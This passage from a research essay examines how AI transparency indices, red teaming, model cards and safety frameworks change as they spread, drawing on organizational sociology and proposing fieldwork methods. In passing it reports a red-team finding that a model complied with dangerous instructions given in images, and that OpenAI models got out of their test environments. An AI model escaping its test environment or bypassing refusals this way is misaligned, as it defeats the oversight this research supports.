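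The index changed between editions, so we can't conclude from its scores alone that transparency improved for a year and then collapsed. The table draws on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
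| Who gathered the information | The index team | The developers | Seven of the companies, and the index team for the other six |
| Indicators | 100 original | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted and 55 new |

In 2023 the index team searched for public information. In 2024 it asked developers to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from the team's request, which gave developers a reason and a form to disclose more. The team published the reports, so transparency did increase, but the rise doesn't show how much developers would have disclosed without being asked.

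Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The index team prepared reports for six important companies that did not, and these scored on average about half as much as the reports companies prepared themselves. The gap may exist because companies can disclose information that outsiders can't find, or because companies that decline are more secretive in general. The scores can't fully separate these explanations.

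About two-thirds of the index's 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in which companies were included. The average for the nine companies included in both years fell by only 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Many of the questions also became harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier because a company could now earn the point by naming a supplier that held the missing information.

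### Companies scored in every edition

Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| **Average** | **36** | **54** | **43** | **+7** |

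Keeping the companies the same removes one source of confusion but leaves the other two. Google's scores of 40 and 41 do not mean that it disclosed about the same amount in both years, because most of the questions were different. Anthropic's small fall in 2025 may be partly due to the company no longer writing its own report.

Rankings are somewhat safer to compare across editions, since all six companies face the same questions within each edition. Meta fell from first of the six in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. New questions can favour some companies over others, but it is hard to attribute a reversal this large to the questions alone, especially as both companies still wrote their own reports in 2025.

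Individual answers are better evidence of change than totals. Three companies gave less information on the same subject for a later flagship model than for an earlier one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of chips used to train Llama 2, but only the type for Llama 4.

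IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025; the company was not in the 2023 edition. The criteria had mostly become stricter, so the rise probably reflects a real increase in disclosure. Presentation may also have helped, because the index team supplied sample answers for the first time and IBM followed their format closely.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, but other researchers have since used its indicators to make a more consistent comparison. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of them to 41 model releases, some several years old. All 24 concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

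A total score can stay the same even when the individual disclosures change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models, both scored 17 out of 24, but the later release gained three disclosures and lost three others. Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, not those that readers had on each release date, so their comparison of older and newer models does not show how each model's documentation changed after release. They also warn that a zero means only that the documents did not meet the criterion, so the developer may still have done the work.

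### What the documents leave out

The same warning applies to safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public policy, or do the reverse. Microsoft's staff may have discussed improvements to their framework only once a year, even when the framework committed them to doing so every six months. If so, the 2026 revision made the document match what staff already did, and Zhu's code of "weakened" records a change only in the text.

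The opposite error is harder to find because comparing versions doesn't reveal it. Suppose a framework commits a company to "red-team each model before release", and the company replaces a month of testing by outside chemists with an overnight run of automated prompts. The comparison would count the sentence as unchanged, although different people would be doing different work and producing a different kind of result.

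## Why practices change when they spread

A company might replace outside chemists with automated prompts because its models now need thousands of tests a week, because a vendor sells automated tests as a package, or because it wants to spend less while keeping the word "red-team" in its framework. The published framework would look the same in each case. Sociologists and organization researchers have several explanations for such changes, most developed by studying subjects far from AI. The explanations differ on who changes a practice, when they change it, and who finds out about the change.

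### Translation

In the 1970s three French researchers tried to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. They had seen Japanese growers raise larvae on underwater collectors, safe from predators, and wanted to do the same at home. The French scallops were a different species, and nobody knew whether their larvae would attach to a collector.

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, divides the researchers' effort into four overlapping "moments":

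- **Problematization:** They defined the problem so that everyone needed their research. Fishermen who wanted a future income and scientists who wanted knowledge both had to know whether the larvae would attach.
- **Interessement:** They tried to hold the others in these roles.
- **Enrolment:** They worked out how the roles fitted together.
- **Mobilization:** They tried to make sure that each group's representatives really spoke for it.

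The project ran into trouble at the last stage. In later years few larvae attached, and fishermen dredged the stock their representatives had agreed to protect. Callon argues that translation never ends and can always fail.

Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges brought the idea to the study of organizations in "Travels of Ideas", a chapter of Czarniawska and Sevón's *Translating Organizational Change* (1996). In their account, people turn an idea into an object such as a text, and others read the text in their own ways and then act on a revised version (summarized in *Interlingual translation and the transfer of value-infused practices*). Czarniawska sees organizations as imitators that rework fashionable ideas to suit their needs and means. *Barbara Czarniawska* (Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist, 2017) explains that the results are often unexpected but not necessarily bad.

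Translation predicts that a practice will change whenever a new organization adopts it, to suit the problem the adopter is trying to solve. The 2020 proposal, for example, offered red teaming to AI developers who needed to back up their safety claims. But this prediction is loose enough to fit almost any change. The word "translation" also covers several theories. *Archetypes of Translation* (O'Mahoney, 2016) reviewed 128 works in management studies and found four perspectives with quite different assumptions.

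### Early and late adopters

Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) make sharper predictions in *Made to Fit*. They describe each adopter's version of a practice by its fidelity (how closely it resembles the previous version) and its extensiveness (how fully the organization carries it out). In the most extreme cases of fidelity, organizations have copied policies word for word, including typing errors.

Fidelity is measured against the previous version, not the original, so small changes can add up. If each adopter keeps 90% of the features it receives, about 59% of the original features remain after five adoptions (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

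Organizations adapt a practice mainly because it fits them badly in one of three ways. Ansari and colleagues expect the practice to change differently over time depending on the kind of misfit.

| Misfit | Early adopters | Late adopters | Why the pattern changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: it clashes with the adopter's technology | Copy it closely, on a small scale | Modify it and use it widely | People learn more about the practice |
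| Cultural: it clashes with the adopter's values | Modify it and use it widely | Copy it closely but use it little | Pressure to conform grows |
| Political: it threatens someone's interests | Copy it closely and use it fully | Modify it and use it little | Scrutiny fades and opponents win compromises |

Just-in-time production is an example of the technical pattern. Early adopters used it only to control the pace of production and cut inventory, while later ones expanded it into a general strategy for eliminating waste.

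For red teaming, the framework's prediction depends on the main misfit. If the difficulty is technical, later adopters should test more extensively than early ones, but if findings threaten a profitable launch, they should test less. The framework is a set of propositions, so someone still has to check which happened.

### A test in 2,700 hospitals

The classic test of such a pattern is a study of total quality management (TQM), a management method built on attention to customers, continuous improvement and teamwork. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals. They asked how closely each hospital's version of TQM matched the pattern other adopters had established, and whether the closeness of the match depended on when the hospital adopted TQM.

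Hospitals that adopted total quality management (TQM) early customized it and became more efficient. Later adopters took up the standard form and gained legitimacy, the approval of outsiders who expected a well-run hospital to have such a programme. Finding this pattern required comparing hospitals, because each one adopts a practice either early or late.

According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, the researchers also expected hospitals with many links to other adopters to customize more if they adopted early and conform more if they adopted late. The results supported the overall theory.

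Adoption dates matter because links between hospitals can affect early and late adopters differently. Suppose having many links lowers conformity by 20 points among early adopters and raises it by 20 points among late ones. Researchers who combined equal numbers of both would find no average effect and might conclude that hospitals did not influence one another.

The finding comes from comparing hospitals, and late adopters may have differed from early ones in ways that also affected their efficiency, such as size or money. But Staw and Epstein (2000) cite related research that points in the same direction. In that research, technical criteria predicted who adopted an innovation early but became weaker predictors over time.

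Conformity may not be the last stage. Ansari and colleagues describe later research that found that TQM moved back toward its technical foundations in the mid and late 1990s. Another study found that both early and late adopters had economic and social motives.

### The same test for red teaming and model cards

A researcher could score each developer's first red-teaming programme against those that came before it:

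*conformity = elements that match the earlier majority ÷ all elements compared*

Suppose most earlier developers used single prompts, success rates and automated evaluators, but no outside experts and no rule that a finding can delay a release. A new developer uses single prompts, success rates and outside experts, but no automated evaluators and no such rule. It matches the majority on three of the five elements, so its conformity is 60%.

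If red teaming followed the hospital pattern, later adopters would conform more. Early adopters would fix more failures because they had shaped the tests around their own products. Late adopters would win customers or regulators' approval without fixing more failures.

The repairs matter because developers may also copy a method because it works. If late adopters conform and fix more failures, they have probably learned from others. The test would need dated test plans from several dozen developers, records of what each one repaired, and some measure of outside approval. Public documents contain part of the test plan data, but developers keep most repair records confidential.

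Model cards would be easier to study because Hugging Face keeps the edit history of each project. A researcher could compare a card's first version with the sections that were common at the time. Measuring the benefit would be harder, since it comes from people deciding not to use unsuitable models.

Law complicates both tests because companies that sign the EU code of practice accept the same conditions for model evaluations, so their programmes should become more alike whether or not they care about their reputations. Developers outside the code would be a useful comparison group.

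### Shared words and standard products

Translation explains why the work changes as a practice spreads, but not why the practice keeps its name. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer offered an answer in their 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Amateur collectors, professional biologists and conservationists contributed to the museum for different reasons. Their maps shared the outline of California, but the collectors' showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological zones.

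Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that different groups share but can adapt to their own needs. If a safety practice is a boundary object, its name and outward form should last while local versions become less alike.

Vendors have the opposite effect. A supplier keeps the features that most customers can use and drops or isolates the rest, a process Pollock and Williams call generification. Customers then adjust their work to the product. Organizations that share a vendor should therefore become more alike, even under different regulators, and the practice should lose details that mattered at only one site.

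Losing those details can make a product less useful. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which AI developers found general-purpose fairness-checking tools hard to use on their own products. A standard red-teaming product could be similarly hard to use on a therapy chatbot or in a benefits office.

### Formal rules and daily work

In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. When a structure gets in the way of daily work, the organization keeps it for display and lets the work continue separately. This separation, called decoupling, implies that documents will change more than the work does.

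Ren and colleagues apply two versions of the idea to red teaming. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when a company promises a red-team exercise and skips it. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the work does not achieve its purpose, as when a team tests thousands of listed keywords and misses every unlisted danger. An observer inside the company could detect the skipped exercise, but detecting the missed dangers would also require evidence of later harm.

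*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that more regulation can reduce a company's control over its AI systems. As committees and compliance teams multiply, authority spreads among them, while the vendor that supplies the model controls how it works. The company is still accountable for the system but can barely change it. The paper contains no data, and its argument applies better to a bank that buys a model than to a laboratory that builds one.

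Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how such structures affect the law itself. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left much of what employers had to do unclear. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Courts gradually accepted these as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Edelman's account predicts that firms will devise a structure, the law will adopt it, and officials will then treat it as proof of compliance.

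AI safety frameworks have gone through the first two steps. Developers published them voluntarily before the EU code called for them and California's SB 53 required them. Laws also influence what the frameworks say. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework follows SB 53's wording on updates almost exactly, then adds a promise to publish a change log. Enforcement is too recent to show whether officials will take the final step.

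### Decoupling or structural secrecy

A company can also mislead outsiders without anyone planning it. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly broken the rules. In her account, work was so specialized that no part of the organization could see how its small departures from the standard had added up, a condition she called structural secrecy.

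Both explanations predict incomplete change logs. Under structural secrecy, the people who write the log miss changes they don't know about. Zhu argues that these gaps should be uneven but not favour the company. Decoupling predicts that unfavourable changes will be less visible, because the organization is maintaining an appearance.

Zhu's finding that developers disclose weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones therefore favours decoupling. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, all except Anthropic's first.

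Zhu also finds signs of structural secrecy. Many accounts gave only the theme of a revision, such as less prescriptive requirements, and did not list the commitments that changed. The people who planned the revision might see it the same way. These partly announced changes account for nearly all of the gap, so the evidence for decoupling is weaker than it first appears.

Zhu does not infer intent from the pattern, and notes that the people who write change logs may be those who support the new measures. If one team adds commitments and writes the log while another loosens old ones, this division of work could make the log flattering even if nobody intended it.

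Drafting records would help to distinguish decoupling from structural secrecy. Decoupling is the better explanation if the log's writers knew about a weakening and left it out, and structural secrecy is better if nobody had told them. Even then, a misleading log shows only a gap between two public texts. Showing decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense also requires evidence about the work itself.

### When the models change

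Some practices change because the models do, which takes no theory of organizations to explain. A model card for a system that can break into computers has reason to cover hacking, unlike a card for a smile detector. After OpenAI's models got out of their test environments, the company had to include those environments in its adversarial testing, along with the models' replies. Developers could use programs to reward correct mathematics and code only once their models solved enough problems to learn from.

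If model capability causes a change in a practice, developers with similarly capable models should make the change at about the same time, even if they have different vendors and regulators, and developers with weaker models should make it later or not at all.

Technical and social causes often work together. Callon insists on describing both in the same terms, and the scallop project he studied depended on the larvae as well as the fishermen. But greater capability does not explain every change that occurred as models improved, such as why a developer would drop a promise of outside access or why bias would receive a smaller share of attention in a system card.

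### Matching explanations to cases

| Case | Explanation | Evidence | Does another fit equally well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories adopt the term "red teaming" | Translation | OpenAI quoted a definition that covers plans and organizations, but its experts tested only a model. | Yes, boundary objects: OpenAI kept the label because its collaborators used it. |
| Researchers settle on one measure of red teaming | Late conformity | Of 76 papers, 66 reported the attack success rate. | Yes, technical need: a shared measure allows comparisons. |
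| Companies test to satisfy a regulator | Decoupling | An engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second least compliant. | No |
| Model cards fill with standard text | Generification | Two tools supplied the text of most environmental sections on Hugging Face. | Yes, decoupling: a filled section can stand in for work nobody did. |
| System cards add tests of dangerous capabilities | More capable models | Anthropic reported such tests in 2024, before SB 53 took effect. | No, though the law may explain later additions. |
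| Laws require safety frameworks | Edelman's account | Developers published frameworks before the law required them. | Not for the sequence, but the last step is untested. |
| Preference-based fine-tuning turns toward helpfulness | Translation | Zephyr's developers kept the method and left safety out of their aims. | Partly: cheaper training let small teams with other aims adopt it. |
| Change logs omit weakened commitments | Decoupling | Developers announce strengthened commitments more often. | Nearly: structural secrecy fits if separate teams made the changes. |

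More data could settle some of the ties. On Hugging Face, a researcher could compare cards written with and without the automatic tools. If people who write their own cards also fill the environmental section with empty phrases, the tools are not the main cause. For the red-teaming label, letters, contracts or interviews could show whether OpenAI's collaborators knew they were using the term differently.

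## What single-laboratory studies show and what they miss

Letters and interviews can show what people wrote down or remember about a decision. A researcher has to be there to watch people make the decision, which usually means choosing one place and staying in it.

### What an observer in a laboratory can see

The model for this research is *Laboratory Life* (1979) by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. Latour spent about two years at the Salk Institute in California, watching scientists who studied brain hormones. Their published papers presented settled facts. In the laboratory, he saw what papers rarely record, as the scientists argued about which readings to trust and dropped claims they could not defend.

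An observer may also notice skills that people can't easily put into words, such as a tester's sense that a chatbot is about to stop refusing. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists could not build a new kind of laser from published instructions alone and needed contact with someone who had already built one. This finding, the classic evidence for tacit skill, came from comparing several laboratories rather than observing one.

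### Three months in an AI lab

Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, applied the method to a small AI lab in Belgrade. The lab belongs to a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organization that helps small and developing countries with diplomacy. From October to December 2023, Wu followed the lab's work on a system that transcribes and summarizes international conferences.

The staff had to decide what a good summary was. A linguist taught them to treat a conference session as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to break each answer into key points and supporting facts. The organization's lead reporter instead wanted to know what speakers had said that they had not said in earlier years. Someone who read only the finished summaries could not tell that these three people had shaped them.

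The lab's manager worried instead that the chatbot's search tool, which matched the meaning of short passages, could miss the context needed to interpret them. For example, a passage quoting Donald Trump on a border wall may state official American policy or only his own opinion, depending on whether he was president at the time. The manager called this a performance problem. Wu argues that it was also an ethical one, because it could give a user a false idea of a country's position. If Wu had asked the staff only about their ethics work, this concern might never have come up.

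Wu proposes that AI labs let social scientists keep "ethnographic audit trails". Programmers already use software that records every change to their code. The social scientists would keep a separate log of why people made important changes, what alternatives they had and who influenced the choice. Auditors could later use this log as evidence.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal. Wu acknowledges that an ethnographer could not explain every small change and would need experience to recognise the important ones. The ethnographer would also report back to the staff, which Wu hopes would encourage them to think about ethics. That may be good for the lab, but it would make the log a less reliable record of how the lab would have behaved unobserved. Wu's own study has this difficulty, because Wu was a paid intern at the organization and wrote some of the system's instructions for summarizing.

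Three months was also too short to see the outcome. The lab began a new round of experiments on the search tool in December 2023, and these were still under way when Wu wrote the paper. A study of one lab also could not show whether others handle such problems the same way.

### A hundred products at Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period inside one company. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, mainly to look for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fool older kinds of machine-learning model. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It was increasingly testing for harmful content, and had built software to automate many attacks because testing everything by hand was no longer practical.

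The cases show how many kinds of work one team can do under one name. In one operation, testers found that a model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image. In another, they imitated an average user with no wish to cause harm. They asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, made 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. They also found an outdated component in a video application that could let an attacker reach the company's internal resources.

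This account of Microsoft's red team follows one site over time, but the people who did the work also wrote the account and chose the cases. The red team identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. Of the five case studies, only the one about the outdated component reports a repair. Readers therefore learn much more about how testers find failures than about what happens afterward.

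Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the changes in their work to more capable AI and a larger number of products. Both explanations are plausible, but an outside researcher would also want to know what customers, company lawyers and regulators had demanded, and to hear from a product team that disagreed with a finding.

### A community without a single site

Some influences on a laboratory come from places its staff visited before they were hired. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied such places in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography of the AI safety community. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of threats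 to humanity's existence.

The researchers examined four parts of this community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. People and money connect them. A student might read a forum, follow its career advice and join a company that builds language models. An ethnographer at the company would meet the new employee but would not see how the forum had shaped the employee's view of which risks are important.

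The study has the opposite weakness. It can show how ideas reach people who work in companies, universities and policy organizations, but not how much those ideas affect their daily work. In a talk at Princeton, Ahmed also presented ongoing research on the work practices of people in AI alignment, which could help fill this gap.

The community may also be less united than the term suggests. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed, who recalled people saying they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Ahmed also described computer science professors who accepted money from a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX without looking into its ideology. A map of grants would connect these professors to the community but not show what they believed.

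### Five tests of the wider design

Whether research at several sites and dates reveals more depends on the question. For some questions, researchers could collect data on a few separate visits, which is much cheaper than staying throughout.

To find out whether a local habit is general, researchers need to compare many organizations, but they don't need to follow them over time. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking, which other Microsoft teams carry out with standard datasets. Yet most of the red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed reported an attack success rate, which is the kind of score a benchmark produces. Someone who had studied only Microsoft might wrongly think that everyone separates red teaming from benchmarking. Feffer and colleagues needed only one comparison of six exercises to show how much red teaming varied.

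In a snapshot of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends only to about 28%, so independent checks are probably uncommon.

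The direction of influence between laboratories and regulators is harder to establish because it can change. Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic later echoed California's law in its compliance framework. A researcher who arrived at Anthropic in 2026 might see only a company following the law, while one who had studied the legislature might see only politicians adopting an industry idea. Establishing the full sequence requires evidence from both places at several dates.

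Snapshots were enough in this case because the texts are dated and share wording, but they would not be enough to trace influence that was never written down. For example, successive drafts of the EU code of practice show that its rules on outside testers changed, but not which conversations led to the changes.

A purpose that disappears from one kind of document may survive in another. Results for different groups of people take up a smaller share of system cards than they did of the first model cards, but Annex IV of the EU AI Act will require such results for high-risk systems. A reader of system cards would therefore be wrong to think the purpose had vanished, though this does not prove that it moved from one document to the other.

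Zhu similarly searched companion documents for missing commitments. Snapshots can answer this question if they cover the right places, but researchers may learn which places those are only by following the purpose as it moves.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that labour becomes harder to trace when companies divide it into small pieces and outsource it to workers around the world. A laboratory's engineers may receive a vendor's report and know little about how the testers produced it. Ren and colleagues had to speak to testers at outsourcing firms to learn that managers sometimes wanted the defending side to win.

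A single round of interviews revealed this pressure but could not show that outsourcing had caused it. Employees also face pressures. Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. To measure the effect of outsourcing, researchers would need data from before the contract, which they would have only if they were lucky or already studying the company.

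A study looking for abandoned versions of a document gains more from adding dates than from adding sites. Anthropic's change log describes four versions of its compliance framework, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the log against them. Zhu recovered 14 files for the wider study from the Internet Archive, which saves old web pages. Yearly snapshots would miss any version that was published and withdrawn between them. The non-profit Midas Project reduces this risk by monitoring AI companies' policy documents and logging edits, including ones the companies did not announce.

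But many abandoned ideas never reach a published version. An observer in one laboratory could record an option that staff discussed on Monday and dropped on Tuesday, while an archive of every public document would miss it. For finding abandoned ideas, adding more sites cannot replace observing one laboratory from the inside.

None of the findings in these five tests required anyone to stay at several sites for years, partly because nobody has done so for AI safety practices. The existing evidence therefore could not include findings that depend on a continuous presence, and we can infer little from their absence about how valuable they would be.

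### Objections and replies

The most obvious cost of adding sites is thinner observation. A researcher with one year could spend all of it in one laboratory. Divided equally among four sites and three dates, the same year allows one month per visit:

*12 months ÷ (4 sites × 3 dates) = 1 month*

That is a third of the time Wu had for a study that was already short. Interviews allow even less time, and most of those by Ren and colleagues averaged 46 minutes.

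A team can restore some of the lost depth. In *What Is the Place of Safety in Science?*, Silbey planned a study of this kind on a system for managing environmental and health hazards in scientific laboratories. A single office would introduce the system, but laboratories in different fields might experience it differently. Silbey also proposed to compare ethnographers who worked alone, in collaboration and in teams, to test whether teamwork made their findings more accurate. The test would be useful because teams can also make mistakes, for example if their members use the same word for different observations. Studying tacit skill probably still requires months in one place.

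Extra sites also make access harder. If four organizations each have an even chance of agreeing to give access and decide independently, all four will agree about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Wu noticed a "skill-to-access ratio" in Belgrade, where people who could help with difficult programming gained more trust and saw more of the system.

In several studies, researchers gained access or expertise through a job. Wu was an intern at the organization, and Bullwinkel and colleagues worked for Microsoft. So did Gillespie and colleagues, although they used no internal company information for their essay. One researcher in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues took part while interning at IBM. Employment can let researchers see more but may also make them reluctant to offend their employer.

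Researchers do not need equal access to every organization. Aradau, Blanke and Pelizza convened a 2026 conference panel on methods for studying AI, and its papers include two examples. One team is spending two years on a Danish government taskforce, whose fourteen civil servants are to organize the use of AI across public services. A doctoral student gained access to documents and key staff at a multinational financial company, and paid particular attention to its dealings with regulators and consultants. Neither organization is a leading AI laboratory, where secrecy is likely to be stricter. But a researcher studying a government body or a customer may see its side of a relationship that the laboratory keeps private.

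Researchers who cannot get inside a laboratory often rely on its public text, which may change even when the work does not. There is little field research to check that text against. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. To make claims about the work itself, researchers need at least some interviews with people who did it or received the results.

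A study that tracks the term "red teaming" will miss the same work done under another name. Microsoft's team describes attacks by the system under test, the person the tester imitates, the methods, the weakness and the possible impact. A researcher could describe exercises at different organizations in the same terms and match similar ones, whatever they are called. The researcher would also need to record who receives the results, since identical attacks can serve different purposes.

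Hindsight can distort any study that covers several years. Once researchers know that a practice spread, they may treat its success as inevitable and ignore places where people gave it up. Ahmed told Hendrix about asking the other researchers in 2022 why their study would matter if the community dissolved a year later. They answered that it would still help explain how enthusiasm for AI leads people to accept certain beliefs. The community grew instead, but their reason for studying it had not depended on that. Researchers can guard against hindsight in the same way by writing down their expectations early and continuing to follow sites that drop the practice.

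Even a long study of many sites provides weak evidence about causes. With four organizations, a researcher can rarely rule out other explanations for a change, and studies of one site are no better. For example, Microsoft's explanation for its red team's growth would be more convincing if a company with equally capable models but few products had seen less growth. A study of more companies makes such comparisons possible, although it may not find a company that differs in only one way.

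Finally, AI may change faster than fieldwork can follow. Wu's observations were eight months old when the paper came out in August 2024. A description of the best way to attack a particular model may be useless by then. But some things probably change more slowly, such as who receives a finding and who can stop a release. Ahmed describes the community study as close to "a contemporary history", written before people forget how certain ideas became accepted, and work of this kind stays useful after the models in it are obsolete.

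### Methods that work together

No single method meets all these objections, but combining methods can offset some of their weaknesses. A conference paper from August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, combines three sources that require no access to a company: published safety experiments, co-authorship networks, and job advertisements. The networks show that researchers with both academic and commercial credentials connect universities to companies. Job advertisements could also help a study of red teaming, because an employer may describe familiar work under a new title.

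| Combination | How it could work for red teaming | Objections it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One long stay and several short ones | One ethnographer spends a year at a vendor while colleagues visit two of its customers and a regulator | Thin observation and difficult access |
| Audit trails at two linked sites | Observers at a laboratory and its vendor log decisions under the same headings | Hindsight and dependence on public text |
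| A frequent archive, followed by interviews | Software saves public documents every week, and researchers ask their writers about unexplained changes | Rapid change and dependence on public text |
| Networks, job advertisements and descriptions of tasks | Researchers trace people and skills between organizations, then compare what they do | Difficult access and changes of name |

The second combination requires a compromise. Wu wants the ethnographer to start without a fixed set of values or topics, and does not consider easy comparison between cases the main benefit of an audit trail. Shared headings would make two sites comparable but might lead observers to overlook anything that doesn't fit them. Observers could keep a few common headings, such as who received a finding and what happened next, and leave the rest of the log open.

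Causal claims need further evidence, which researchers could get from a vendor's ordinary business decisions. If a vendor introduces a new report template to some customers six months before others, researchers can compare how the two groups handle findings during those months. The comparison would be fairer if the vendor chose the order for reasons unrelated to safety, such as contract renewal dates.
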